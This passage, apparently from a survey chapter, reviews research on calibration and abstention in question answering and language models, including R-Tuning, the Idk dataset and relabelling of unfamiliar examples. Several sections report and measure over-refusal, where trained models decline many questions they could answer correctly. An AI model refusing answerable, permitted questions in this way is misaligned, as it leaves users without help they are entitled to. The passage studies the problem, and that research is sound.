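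MSP worked badly on these mixtures because answers given with the same confidence were not equally accurate across datasets. When the BERT model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the unseen questions. No single threshold suits both, because one low enough to accept most good SQuAD answers also accepts many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

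To correct for this, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether the BERT model's answer is right. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the proposed answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on questions that the BERT model had already answered, each labeled by whether the answer was correct. Half came from SQuAD questions held back from the model's training, and half came from the available outside dataset. The calibrator's estimate replaced MSP as the confidence score.

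The table shows how many questions each system could answer while being right on 80% or 90% of them:

| System | Use of the outside dataset | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MSP | To train the answering model | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator | None | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator | To train the calibrator | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect prediction of errors | None | 74.9% | 66.6% |

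The last row follows from the BERT model's accuracy, which would be about 59.9% if it had to answer every question in the mixture. A perfect calibrator would accept all the correct answers, then add wrong ones until accuracy fell to 80%, giving a coverage of 59.9 divided by 0.8, or 74.9%.

At 80% accuracy, the model could answer about 630 more of the 8,000 test questions with the best calibrator than with MSP. The outside data was more useful for training the calibrator than for training the answering model. Adding 2,000 outside questions to the BERT model's training helped it on the dataset they came from but usually helped little on the others.

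This advantage disappears if the developer has examples from the dataset that users will draw on. It is then better to use those examples to train the BERT model to answer questions than to train the calibrator to decide when to abstain. Training the BERT model gave an area under the risk–coverage curve of 16.35, compared with 17.87 for training the calibrator. This area is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

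### Rejecting only the errors

Outlier exposure would suggest instead detecting questions that do not come from SQuAD and refusing them. This would lose many right answers, because the SQuAD-trained model that Kamath and colleagues used correctly answered 48.4% of questions from TriviaQA, 44.9% from HotpotQA, 42.8% from Natural Questions and 40.5% from NewsQA. Fewer would be lost on SearchQA, where it answered only 18.0% correctly.

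They also tested the idea by training the same random forest on the same features to predict whether a question came from SQuAD instead of whether the answer was right. Using that prediction as the confidence score reduced coverage at 80% accuracy to 37.9%, well below the coverage of plain MSP.

The poor result has more than one cause. A perfect detector that answered every SQuAD question and rejected the rest would have 50% coverage and about 81% accuracy. This is slightly better than MSP, although it would discard nearly 390 correct answers for every 1,000 unseen questions. It could not reach 90% accuracy, because it cannot distinguish correct SQuAD answers from wrong ones. The actual detector did much worse, so it must also have failed to separate the datasets reliably.

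The calibrator combines both kinds of information. It did about as well as MSP when the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unseen ones, and better when the test mixed the two. This suggests that it is better than MSP at comparing confidence across datasets, but not much better at ranking answers within one dataset.

Judging from the appendix's figures for each half of the mixture, the extra coverage appears to have come almost entirely from SQuAD questions. At 80% overall accuracy, the calibrator answered about 76% of them and MSP answered 59%. On unseen questions, both answered between 36% and 37%, and the accuracy of those answers rose only from 58.0% with MSP to 59.6% with the calibrator, so about 40% were still wrong. The calibrator could answer more of the familiar questions because its threshold didn't have to compensate as much for overconfidence on unfamiliar ones.

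### What the calibrator learned

The calibrator improved on MSP for every pair of datasets, and the gains were larger when the outside dataset resembled the unseen one. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both take their passages from the web, each helped with the other. NewsQA, the only other dataset whose passages are not from Wikipedia, helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, which the researchers attribute to its multi-step questions.

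Passage length was one of the more useful features. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%, a bigger loss than from leaving out the outside dataset. Long passages contain more candidate answers, so lower confidence on them is reasonable. But length can also reveal which dataset a question comes from. In the versions that Sen and Saffari used, the average passage had 120 words in SQuAD and 709 in NewsQA. If a calibrator learned from NewsQA to assign lower confidence to long passages, that would not help much on HotpotQA, whose passages are short and come from Wikipedia. This may be another reason why results on HotpotQA improved so little.

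Length could not replace the answering model's own confidence. When the researchers removed all five probabilities, coverage fell to 24.6%. The lower four probabilities were more useful than the top one, perhaps because they show whether the model has one close alternative to its answer or many weak ones.

Some of the calibrator's apparent mistakes were not mistakes. In a test with NewsQA as the outside dataset and TriviaQA as the unseen one, the researchers read 100 of the cases where the calibrator gave the highest confidence to an answer marked wrong. In 62, the answer was acceptable but differed from the official one or covered slightly different words. Among 100 cases where the calibrator gave a correct answer too little confidence, 25 had passages without enough evidence to support the answer. Low confidence is arguably appropriate in those cases, since the BERT model had only guessed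 correctly.

The outside dataset also played a fairly small role in these results. The calibrator gained 7.8 points of coverage over MSP in total, and 5.4 of these came without any outside questions. *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (2022) similarly found that better calibration improved selective answering without access to out-of-distribution data.

Kamath and colleagues found another strong method that needed no outside questions. They ran BERT 30 times on each question, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and averaged the probability of its answer. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 57.5%, slightly above the basic calibrator's. A calibrator that used these repeated runs reached 58.4% with SQuAD alone and 60.0% with the outside dataset. The method makes the system about 30 times slower, but its results show that much of the useful information was already in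 the answering model.

### Calibrating language models

Learning from graded answers also works with language models. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports that 1,000 graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000. Confidence estimates trained on multiple-choice questions often beat an untrained baseline on open-ended questions, and vice versa. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder. A small classifier using the model's internal features didn't transfer well in that direction, but fine-tuning the model itself did. Kamath's calibrator used only the answering model's outputs and two lengths, which may have been too little information to learn anything as general.

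A change of domain can still distort a model's confidence. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in fine-tuned language models that chose between listed options. The error was 0.02 to 0.04 on familiar data and 0.08 to 0.17 on new domains.

Thresholds can fail to transfer as well. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests thresholds chosen to keep errors below a limit. For Qwen and Gemma models, thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, were so strict that the systems answered nothing on a different set of science questions. Thresholds set on Natural Questions also produced no answers on TriviaQA. The paper concludes that thresholds cannot transfer between such open-domain datasets. But the systems also answered nothing when the threshold was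 set on examples from TriviaQA itself, so the failure can't be due to transfer alone.

### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

Kamath and colleagues tested whether training a system to abstain on unanswerable questions also helps it avoid its own errors on answerable ones. They replaced their answering model with one trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes more than 43,000 unanswerable training questions, and repeated the selective answering test on mixtures of datasets. The change made almost no difference. The area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, went from 18.47 to 18.38 with a calibrator and from 20.54 to 20.81 with MSP.

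For the reverse test, they used the calibrator to detect unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the system returned "no answer". They chose the threshold that gave the best score, counting an answer as right only if it exactly matched an official one. The calibrator scored 54.0% and MSP scored 53.1%, while the majority baseline, which abstains on everything, scored 48.9%. The best of the 2018 models trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 65.1% on the full development set.

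Kamath and colleagues conclude that identifying unanswerable questions is a very different task from knowing when to abstain on unfamiliar data. It makes sense that training on the first task did not help with selective answering. In their NewsQA test, for example, every question had an answer in the passage, so checking whether an answer exists gives no grounds for abstaining. The model's errors there come from failing to find the answer or choosing the wrong words, and the "no answer" labels in SQuAD 2.0 contain no information about those errors.

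The failure in the other direction is more surprising. A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 always gives an answer, so it is wrong on every unanswerable question, and a calibrator that could predict all of the model's errors would reject all of these questions. Kamath's calibrator had learned to predict some errors, but only from answerable questions. Its only features that compared the question with the passage were the BERT model's own probabilities. The BERT model had not been trained to recognize when an answer was missing, so it could be just as confident in a plausible wrong answer as in a right one.

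The experiment used one small answering model and a very simple calibrator, so it doesn't rule out a more complex system that does both tasks well. Tran and colleagues' results suggest some connection between the tasks, since their SQuAD 2.0 models tended to abandon answers that were more likely to be wrong. But those tests used SQuAD passages with added distractions, and the same training did not help Kamath's system choose which questions to refuse across datasets.

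The labels also come from different sources. A crowd worker's judgement that a passage lacks an answer applies to every model, whereas the calibrator's labels come from grading one model's answers. Methods that fine-tune a language model on its own errors also use model-specific labels.

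## Fine-tuning on a model's own errors: R-Tuning and the Idk dataset

A chatbot often has to answer from memory, with no passage to check. Developers can test what it remembers by asking it questions with known answers and grading its responses. Kamath and colleagues used such grades to train a separate calibrator. From 2023, several groups used such grades to fine-tune the language model itself to state its uncertainty or refuse to answer.

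Most of these experiments used the first LLaMA models, Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, which are now old. Newer models can answer more questions correctly and may already have had some training to abstain, so the percentages below may not apply to them.

### How R-Tuning works

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess. Developers train the model on thousands of questions with correct answers, including many answers it did not learn in pretraining, and it has to produce an answer every time. To fix this, the researchers attach a statement of certainty to each training answer.

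One of their test questions asks which field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, and the answer is physics. If this were a training question, the pretrained model would first answer it along with the rest of the training set. The question would go into the uncertain set if the model responded "Music" and into the certain set if it responded "Physics".

The researchers then write a training text for each question, containing the question, the correct answer, and a prompt asking whether the model is sure that it answered accurately from its internal knowledge. The text ends with "I am sure" for questions in the certain set and "I am unsure" for the rest. If the model had guessed "Music" when the correct answer was "Physics", the text would give "Physics" as the answer and end with "I am unsure". The researchers fine-tune the model on these texts for one pass through the data, counting the loss only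 on the answer and the statement of certainty.

After the trained model answers a new question, the system appends the same prompt and the words "I am". It then computes a confidence score by combining the probability of the answer with the probability that the next word is "sure".

Every answer in the training data is correct, so the model isn't trained to recognize wrong ones. It can only learn which questions the pretrained model tended to get wrong.

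A version called R-Tuning-R replaces the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "The answer is unknown", so the model gives either an answer or a refusal, never both. In the real test, it responded to the DuBridge question with "I do not know the answer", while a model with ordinary fine-tuning responded "Music". Some of the phrases are too strong. Hippolyte Le Bas died in Paris, but when asked where he died, R-Tuning-R responded that it was impossible to know. That response would suit an unanswerable question better than one whose answer the model merely doesn't know.

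Another version, R-Tuning-U, can sort the questions without knowing the correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers calculate the entropy of its answers:

u = −Σ p_j ln p_j

Here p_j is the share of the ten responses that give answer j. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69. The method assigns "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the highest entropy. It therefore treats a question as one the model knows if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times.

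### Testing the "meta-skill" claim

Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill", an ability that doesn't depend on a particular task and improves with training on several tasks. In one test, they trained on 15 of the 31 domains in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and tested on the other 16. They made a similar split for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

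They measured average precision (AP), which ranks a model's answers by confidence and averages the share of correct answers above each correct one. Suppose that two of four answers are right. If they have the highest confidence, AP is 100%. If they have the lowest, the shares are 1/3 and 2/4, so AP is 42%. A model that ranks its answers at random gets an AP close to its accuracy, so a higher AP can come from better answers as well as better confidence. These are the results on unseen domains, in percent:

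| Model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 68.42 | 24.75 | 26.08 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 78.08 | 68.69 | 66.38 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 64.12 | 77.41 | 67.38 |

R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in four of the six comparisons. Its largest advantage, 13 points for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, is due in large part to a poor result from ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 14 points lower with the 13B model than with the 7B one. With ordinary fine-tuning, the two models answered about the same share of questions correctly (42% and 43%), so the larger one must have been worse at ranking its answers. At the other two sizes, R-Tuning's ParaRel score was one point higher in one case and three and a half points lower in the other. The 3B model's MMLU scores are about what random guessing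 would give on questions with four options, so it had little knowledge to be confident about.

R-Tuning-R provides a more direct test, because the researchers also report how well the original model does on the questions that R-Tuning-R chooses to answer. From this and the original model's overall accuracy, one can work out how it does on the refused questions. For LLaMA-13B on ParaRel:

| Domains | Questions answered | Original model's accuracy on them | Its accuracy on refused questions | Over-refusal |
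|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 44% | 79% | 12% | 17% |
| Unseen | 30% | 69% | 20% | 40% |

R-Tuning-R was clearly selective even in unseen domains. The original model correctly answered 69% of the questions that R-Tuning-R accepted and only 20% of those it refused. But R-Tuning-R also refused 40% of the questions that the original model got right, more than twice the rate in familiar domains.

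This is the study's best evidence for transfer to new topics, although it used only short factual questions. A cue such as the obscurity of a name might work in every domain. The researchers also found that the questions LLaMA-13B got wrong tended to be difficult for other models. GPT-3.5 gave more varied answers to them, with an average entropy of 0.74, compared with 0.44 for the questions LLaMA-13B got right. A model could therefore learn to recognise generally difficult questions without relying on its own knowledge.

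To test the effect of training on several tasks, the R-Tuning paper trained models on five datasets together and tested them on an unseen one, HaluEval-QA. R-Tuning's AP was higher than ordinary fine-tuning's by 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. But HaluEval-QA has much in common with HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets. Both provide background text, and the paper's examples are questions about which of two magazines started first and which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles. R-Tuning improved AP on HotpotQA by 10 to 16 points. On WiCE, where the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, it lowered the 7B model's AP by 10 points even though WiCE was in the training data.

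A result on one unseen dataset is weak evidence of a task-independent skill. The paper also reports no HaluEval-QA result for a model trained on just one dataset, so it doesn't show that training on more tasks improves transfer.

R-Tuning-U also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning with repeated sampling, in which the model answers each test question ten times and its confidence is the share of responses that agree with the most common answer. On unseen ParaRel domains, LLaMA-13B reached an AP of 80.9% with R-Tuning-U and 69.1% with repeated sampling. Part of the gain came from better answers, since accuracy was 48% with R-Tuning-U and 41% with repeated sampling. But R-Tuning-U also halved the calibration error, from 0.258 to 0.124, so the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

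### Unanswerable questions

The uncertain questions in R-Tuning's training data have correct answers that the model failed to give. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the training would carry over to questions with no answer. They used three sets of these: questions in FalseQA that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats; questions about invented things in NEC, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo; and the unanswerable part of SelfAware.

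Models trained with R-Tuning refused between 87% and 99% of these questions, depending on the model and dataset, and those trained with R-Tuning-R refused at least 97.7%. Models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1% to 35%, even though their prompts allowed them to refuse.

These tests included no answerable questions, because the researchers left out the 2,337 in SelfAware. The LLaMA-7B version of R-Tuning-R also refused 72% of ordinary questions from unseen ParaRel domains and 87% from unseen MMLU subjects. Some of R-Tuning-R's success on unanswerable questions may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

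### The Idk dataset

A single graded answer is a noisy measure of knowledge, because a model can guess correctly or miss a question it usually gets right. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, therefore graded ten responses to each question. They gave the 7B chat version of Llama 2 about 87,600 TriviaQA questions, without the accompanying passages, and counted a response as right if it contained the official answer.

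In the Idk ("I don't know") dataset, a question counts as known only if all ten of the model's responses to it were right. The training target for a known question is one of those correct responses. For any other question, the target is a fixed sentence stating that the question is "beyond the scope of my knowledge".

The threshold is strict. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly would get all ten responses right only 35% of the time, so this method would usually train it to refuse that question. With lower thresholds, the trained model gave more correct answers and fewer refusals.

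Cheng and colleagues compared a prompt that tells the model to admit when it doesn't know with five kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the targets directly.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, to prefer a correct answer over a refusal on known questions and a refusal over a wrong answer on unknown ones.
- Best-of-ten sampling uses similar pairs to train a reward model, which then picks the best of ten responses.
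- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the same reward model for reinforcement learning.
- Hindsight instruction relabelling combines data from every threshold and states a confidence level in the prompt, so that a user can choose how cautious the model should be.

They tested on new TriviaQA questions, Natural Questions, and questions about artificial entities from the ALCUNA dataset. Their main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of all questions that the model either answered correctly or refused when the question counted as unknown. The last row below is calculated from each dataset's proportion of unknown questions.

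| Method | TriviaQA, correct answers | TriviaQA, truthful rate | Natural Questions, correct answers | Natural Questions, truthful rate | ALCUNA, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 66.9% | 19.8% | 61.5% | 91.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 74.8% | 15.9% | 69.9% | 98.0% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 66.5% | 98.1% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 79.0% | 20.6% | 68.0% | 98.3% |
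| PPO | 35.9% | 76.5% | 23.1% | 65.2% | 92.7% |
| Hindsight relabelling | 27.4% | 75.9% | 15.4% | 72.3% | 99.0% |
| Refusing everything | 0% | 55.0% | 0% | 75.4% | 100% |

On Natural Questions, a system that refused every question would have a higher truthful rate than any of the trained models, because 75% of the questions count as unknown. Hindsight relabelling came closest to that rate and also gave the fewest correct answers. ALCUNA provides only weak evidence about transfer, because the prompt alone produced refusals on 92% of its questions.

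The DPO results are more convincing. On Natural Questions, the DPO model gave slightly more correct answers than the prompted model and refused more of the unknown questions (45.6% of the whole test set, compared with 41.7%). Best-of-ten sampling and PPO also increased both, though PPO's increase in refusals was smaller. Greater caution alone would not produce both changes, so some ability to choose which questions to refuse seems to have transferred from TriviaQA to Natural Questions.

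Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on labels made from other models' answers. After supervised fine-tuning on labels made from its own answers, Llama 2 answered 35% of TriviaQA questions and got 83% of those right. With labels from Mistral 7B, it answered 22% and got 85% of those right. With labels from Baichuan2 7B, it answered 11% and got 84% of those right.

The other models' datasets contained more refusals, which could explain why Llama 2 answered less. But a model that answers only a third as many questions should be more accurate if it keeps the ones it is surest of. Llama 2's accuracy hardly rose, so Baichuan's labels probably taught it to refuse many questions it could have answered correctly. A clearer experiment would use the same proportion of refusals in each dataset.

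### Questions the model sometimes gets right

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, also sampled ten responses per question, but their basic method counts a question as known if at least one response is right. A question that the model answers correctly half the time is therefore known under their rule but unknown under Cheng's. Yang's team fine-tuned the 13B chat version of Llama 2 on 8,000 TriviaQA questions.

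In two further versions, the model states its confidence before answering a known question, either as a number or in words. If nine of its ten responses were right, the target might begin "I'm about 90% confident". A third version, Multisample, puts all ten responses into the training data and replaces each wrong one with a refusal. A question with three right responses then appears three times with an answer and seven times with a refusal. A model that fitted this data exactly would refuse that question 70% of the time.

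The table shows how often the models refused. "Errors" are questions the model could not answer correctly either before or after training, and "known" questions are ones the original model got right. The refusal rate on known questions is therefore the over-refusal rate. Non-AmbigQA consists of unambiguous questions from Natural Questions.

| Method | TriviaQA, errors | TriviaQA, known | Non-AmbigQA, errors | Non-AmbigQA, known | Authors of 2023 papers | Simple known questions |
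|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 19.8% | 5.0% | 28.9% | 1.5% |
| One right response in ten | 47.7% | 9.9% | 31.0% | 9.8% | 34.2% | 8.0% |
| Confidence as a number | 61.1% | 12.4% | 47.3% | 12.2% | 87.3% | 5.1% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 51.1% | 13.6% | 79.9% | 3.6% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 64.7% | 24.4% | 86.2% | 9.4% |

The Non-AmbigQA results are good evidence of transfer because the known and unknown questions come from the same source, so a model can't separate them by recognizing the dataset. Multisample refused 65% of the errors and 24% of the known questions, a smaller gap than on TriviaQA but still large.

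A shortcut could more easily explain the even better results in the last two columns. Every question about a 2023 paper has the form "Who wrote the paper", followed by a title. The model itself wrote the simple questions, on topics such as food and films. A model could separate the two sets by their form alone. Asking who wrote famous papers would have tested whether it was responding to the form or to its own lack of knowledge.

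Yang and colleagues conclude that their models respond to what they know "rather than taking a shortcut based on TriviaQA". Their results make a shortcut specific to that dataset unlikely, but don't rule out a broader cue, such as rare names, that works on both quiz questions and web searches.

One of their baselines also supports the concern behind R-Tuning. They fine-tuned the same model on the same 8,000 questions but always used the correct answer as the target. The fine-tuned model got 12% of the simple questions wrong, although the original model had answered all of them correctly.

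*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes an approach in which the model states a confidence between 0 and 1 before it answers. The ideal value is the model's expected accuracy over all the responses it might give, so a model that would be right seven times in ten should state 0.7. This approach needs no dividing line between known and unknown, and a user can decide whether the stated confidence is high enough.

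### Transfer to very different tasks

In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about transfer. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its own answers, replacing the wrong ones with an apology for not having enough knowledge. They used four tasks: puzzles that require several facts to fit together, commonsense reasoning, identifying propaganda techniques in news articles, and MMLU.

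They measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either gives a right answer or refuses when its answer would have been wrong. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, fine-tuning was among the strongest of the 11 existing methods they tried. Abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8% when they trained on one dataset or language model and tested on another.

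This result doesn't necessarily contradict the others. The questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions come from different writers, but both sets ask for short facts. Moving from commonsense reasoning to propaganda techniques changes the task itself, so a model's ability to predict which facts it can recall may be of little use.

Abstain accuracy depends on how often a model refuses, but AP does not. A model trained on a hard dataset learns to refuse most questions and may keep doing so on an easy dataset, even if it ranks the questions well. On the puzzle dataset, where most training targets were refusals, GPT-3.5 ended up refusing every question.

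Poor transfer between language models may even be a good sign, because if the targets record one model's knowledge, they should be wrong for a model with different knowledge. Feng and colleagues treat drops between models and drops between datasets as failures of generalization, but only the drop between datasets is evidence against a model having a general sense of its own knowledge.

### Comparing outlier exposure and refusal training

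Both methods combine ordinary training with examples on which the model should hold back:

| | Outlier exposure | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | Task data with correct labels | Questions the model answers correctly |
| Examples for abstention | Auxiliary outliers | Questions the model answers wrongly |
| Target for abstention | Equal probability for every class | "I don't know" or a similar phrase |
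| Balance between the two | The weight λ | The ratio of unknown to known questions |

The two objectives also have much the same form. Let n_k be the number of known questions and n_u the number of unknown ones. If every training response counts equally, fine-tuning with refusals as targets minimizes, up to a constant factor,

average of [−ln p(answer | q)] + (n_u / n_k) × average of [−ln p(refusal | q′)]

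where q is a known question and q′ an unknown one. The ratio n_u / n_k does the job of λ. In the TriviaQA test set that Cheng and colleagues labelled, 55% of questions were unknown, a ratio of about 1.2. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 1.0 in their 2018 text experiments.

A much lower ratio can also change a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with four newer but small models, including Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma3-4B. They rewrote 2.5% of the responses in the fine-tuning data as abstentions, using varied wording. The models then abstained more often on questions that have no agreed answer. The effect was larger when the researchers rewrote the examples most strongly linked to abstention than when they rewrote random ones. They identified those examples with an influence function, which estimates how each training example affects a behaviour.

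In one of the chosen examples, a user asked whether two pieces of music were similar or "not something you know". The original response compared them vaguely. But Luo and colleagues did not select examples by whether the model could answer correctly, and their main measure was how often it abstained on unanswerable questions. Their experiment shows that a few examples can make a model abstain more often, but not that it learns to tell which questions it can answer.

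### Where the comparison fails

The main difference is what makes an example suitable for abstention. A page of a computer manual is an outlier for every film-review classifier, so developers can reuse one collection of outliers for many of them. The DuBridge question is suitable only for models that don't know his field, so developers must grade each model's answers separately. Llama 2's results with Baichuan's labels suggest that another model's labels are a poor substitute.

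Auxiliary outliers also tend to look different from task data, while unknown questions can look just like known ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the pretrained model's perplexity on each training question, which is lower when the text is more predictable. On ParaRel, LLaMA-13B's average perplexity was 43 for the questions it got right and 49 for those it got wrong. On WiCE, LLaMA-7B's perplexity was slightly lower for the questions it got wrong. On MMLU, the averages were 22 for right answers and 81 for wrong ones, so unusual text is sometimes a strong sign that the model doesn't know the answer. But a detector of unusual text would miss many unknown questions.

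A fixed phrase is also easier to overuse than a uniform output. Training toward a uniform output stops changing the class scores once every class has equal probability, whereas training toward a refusal phrase keeps raising the phrase's probability until it reaches 100%. Because thousands of questions share the same phrase, a model can reduce its loss on all of them by making the phrase more likely on every input.

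Too much outlier exposure and too much refusal training also have different consequences. If outlier exposure lowers a classifier's confidence in the right label from 95% to 55%, that label still ranks first, and a developer can lower the threshold to accept it. If refusal training raises the probability of "I don't know" to 55%, a system that picks the most likely response will no longer give the answer. After supervised fine-tuning on the Idk dataset, Llama 2 refused 84% of unknown questions but also 43% of known ones. R-Tuning's standard version is closer to outlier exposure because it trains the model to give an answer along with its confidence, so the developer can still choose the threshold.

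Finally, refusal labels can go out of date during training. R-Tuning labels each question by whether the model could answer it before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change that. Outlier exposure avoids this problem because a computer manual remains an outlier however well a classifier learns to judge film reviews. On the ParaRel domains used in training, LLaMA-13B answered 42% of test questions correctly before ordinary fine-tuning and 67% after. If the training questions were similar, about 58% of them would carry the label "I am unsure", although a fine-tuned model would get only about a third wrong. Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected form of answer instead of new facts, but the labels would be out of date either way.

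R-Tuning's standard version adds to the problem by teaching the correct answer and doubt about it in the same example. A model that memorizes "Physics" followed by "I am unsure" has learned the right answer, but has also learned to say it is unsure of it. R-Tuning-R avoids this by leaving out the answer, but therefore never teaches it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the training target change as the model learned. They trained on half the data with refusals as usual. On the other half, they calculated separate losses for the correct answer and "unknown" and used only the smaller, so the model could move towards whichever response was already more likely. On unseen ParaRel domains, LLaMA-13B gave 34 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions with this method, compared with 23 right and 7 wrong with R-Tuning-R. It correctly answered some questions that R-Tuning-R would have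 refused, but made three times as many errors.

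## What relabelling unfamiliar examples teaches

A model that refuses more often after training on its own errors may have learned to refuse unfamiliar questions, or it may just have learned to say "I don't know" more often. To tell these apart, an experimenter can keep the training questions and the number of refusals the same and change only which questions get the refusals. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with the pretrained Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

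### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues call a question unfamiliar if it resembles the fine-tuning data in style but requires knowledge the pretrained model lacks. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 responses to each question from the pretrained model and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For MMLU, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct option a probability below about 70% (a negative log-probability above 0.36).

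They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the TriviaQA data and tested it on new TriviaQA questions:

| Training targets | Responses as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to all questions | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More refusals |
| "I don't know" for randomly chosen questions, correct answers for the rest | A mixture of answers and refusals, with no change in the refusal rate |

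The last two versions contained the same proportion of refusals, but only the model trained to refuse unfamiliar questions refused selectively. Kang and colleagues present these results as graphs, without exact percentages.

Their MMLU experiment involved no refusals. It trained two models on data in which half of the questions were unfamiliar. For the first model, the targets for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the options A to D, and for the second, half were B and half were C. The targets for familiar questions were spread evenly for both models. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct option. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each option, while the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, whatever the correct answer was. Training can evidently teach a model to give an arbitrary response to unfamiliar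 questions, not just to admit ignorance.

The researchers explain this as a "blind guess". Suppose that a model can't work out the answers to the unfamiliar training questions and gives the same probabilities p_j to all of them. If a share q_j of these questions has the target j, the average loss is

−Σ q_j ln p_j

which is lowest when p_j = q_j. When half the targets are B and half are C, guessing 50% for each gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while spreading the probability evenly over four options gives ln 4, or 1.39. If every unfamiliar question has the target "I don't know", the model can bring the loss close to zero without learning any new facts. It does need some internal sign that a question is unfamiliar, since otherwise it would give the same guess to familiar questions too.

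### The closest counterpart of outlier exposure

Outlier exposure also trains a model to give one predetermined output on unfamiliar inputs. The MMLU experiment with evenly spread targets has almost the same objective. If the model's probabilities don't depend on the question, the average loss over equal numbers of A, B, C and D is the outlier term H(U; f) for four classes. When a model can't distinguish the correct option from the others, the correct answers act like random labels and push it towards uniform probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore teach appropriate uncertainty on multiple-choice questions. But on open questions, the same training teaches the model to produce some plausible name or date, so a developer who wants refusals has to include them as training targets.

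Kang's method draws familiar and unfamiliar questions from the same dataset, so the model can't separate them by punctuation or a publisher's style, as it can when outlier exposure uses Wikipedia sentences. R-Tuning also uses the model's own errors to choose uncertain examples, but Kang's experiment included random refusals as a control, which the R-Tuning study lacked.

All the test questions came from the same distribution as the training questions, because the researchers wanted to vary only the model's knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that refusal transfers to new questions of the same kind, but not whether it transfers to new subjects, other kinds of unanswerable question or changes in wording. It also doesn't compare models with different knowledge, so it can't rule out that the model relies on a cue such as the rarity of a name.

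### Reward models and longer answers

The same pattern appeared when Kang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of target responses. They gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, a guess could not score lower than abstaining, and the models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored zero, they increasingly abstained. Under that rule, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

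Reward models behaved similarly. Kang and colleagues trained several to judge whether answers were correct. Those trained with only correct answers to unfamiliar questions came to rate answers to such questions as correct, while those trained with only wrong answers to them came to rate them as wrong. A reward model that rates claims it can't check as correct would encourage a chatbot to invent more of them.

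To avoid this, the researchers built what they call a conservative reward model from Llama 2 7B and trained it on Llama 2 7B's own responses. Llama 2 makes many errors on unfamiliar subjects, so its responses about them mostly had low scores. The researchers compared this model with a standard reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses, which include correct facts unfamiliar to Llama 2. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of responses.

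Llama 2 was then trained with each reward model to write short biographies and plot summaries of films and books. With ordinary fine-tuning, 47% of the claims in its biographies were true. This rose to 53% with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. When asked about the puppet series *Sam and Friends*, the model with ordinary fine-tuning invented a yellow dog and his owner, while the one trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

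Low scores on unfamiliar material may not account for all of these gains. The conservative reward model was also trained on responses closer in style to the ones it later scored, which could have made it more accurate in general.

### Learning new facts

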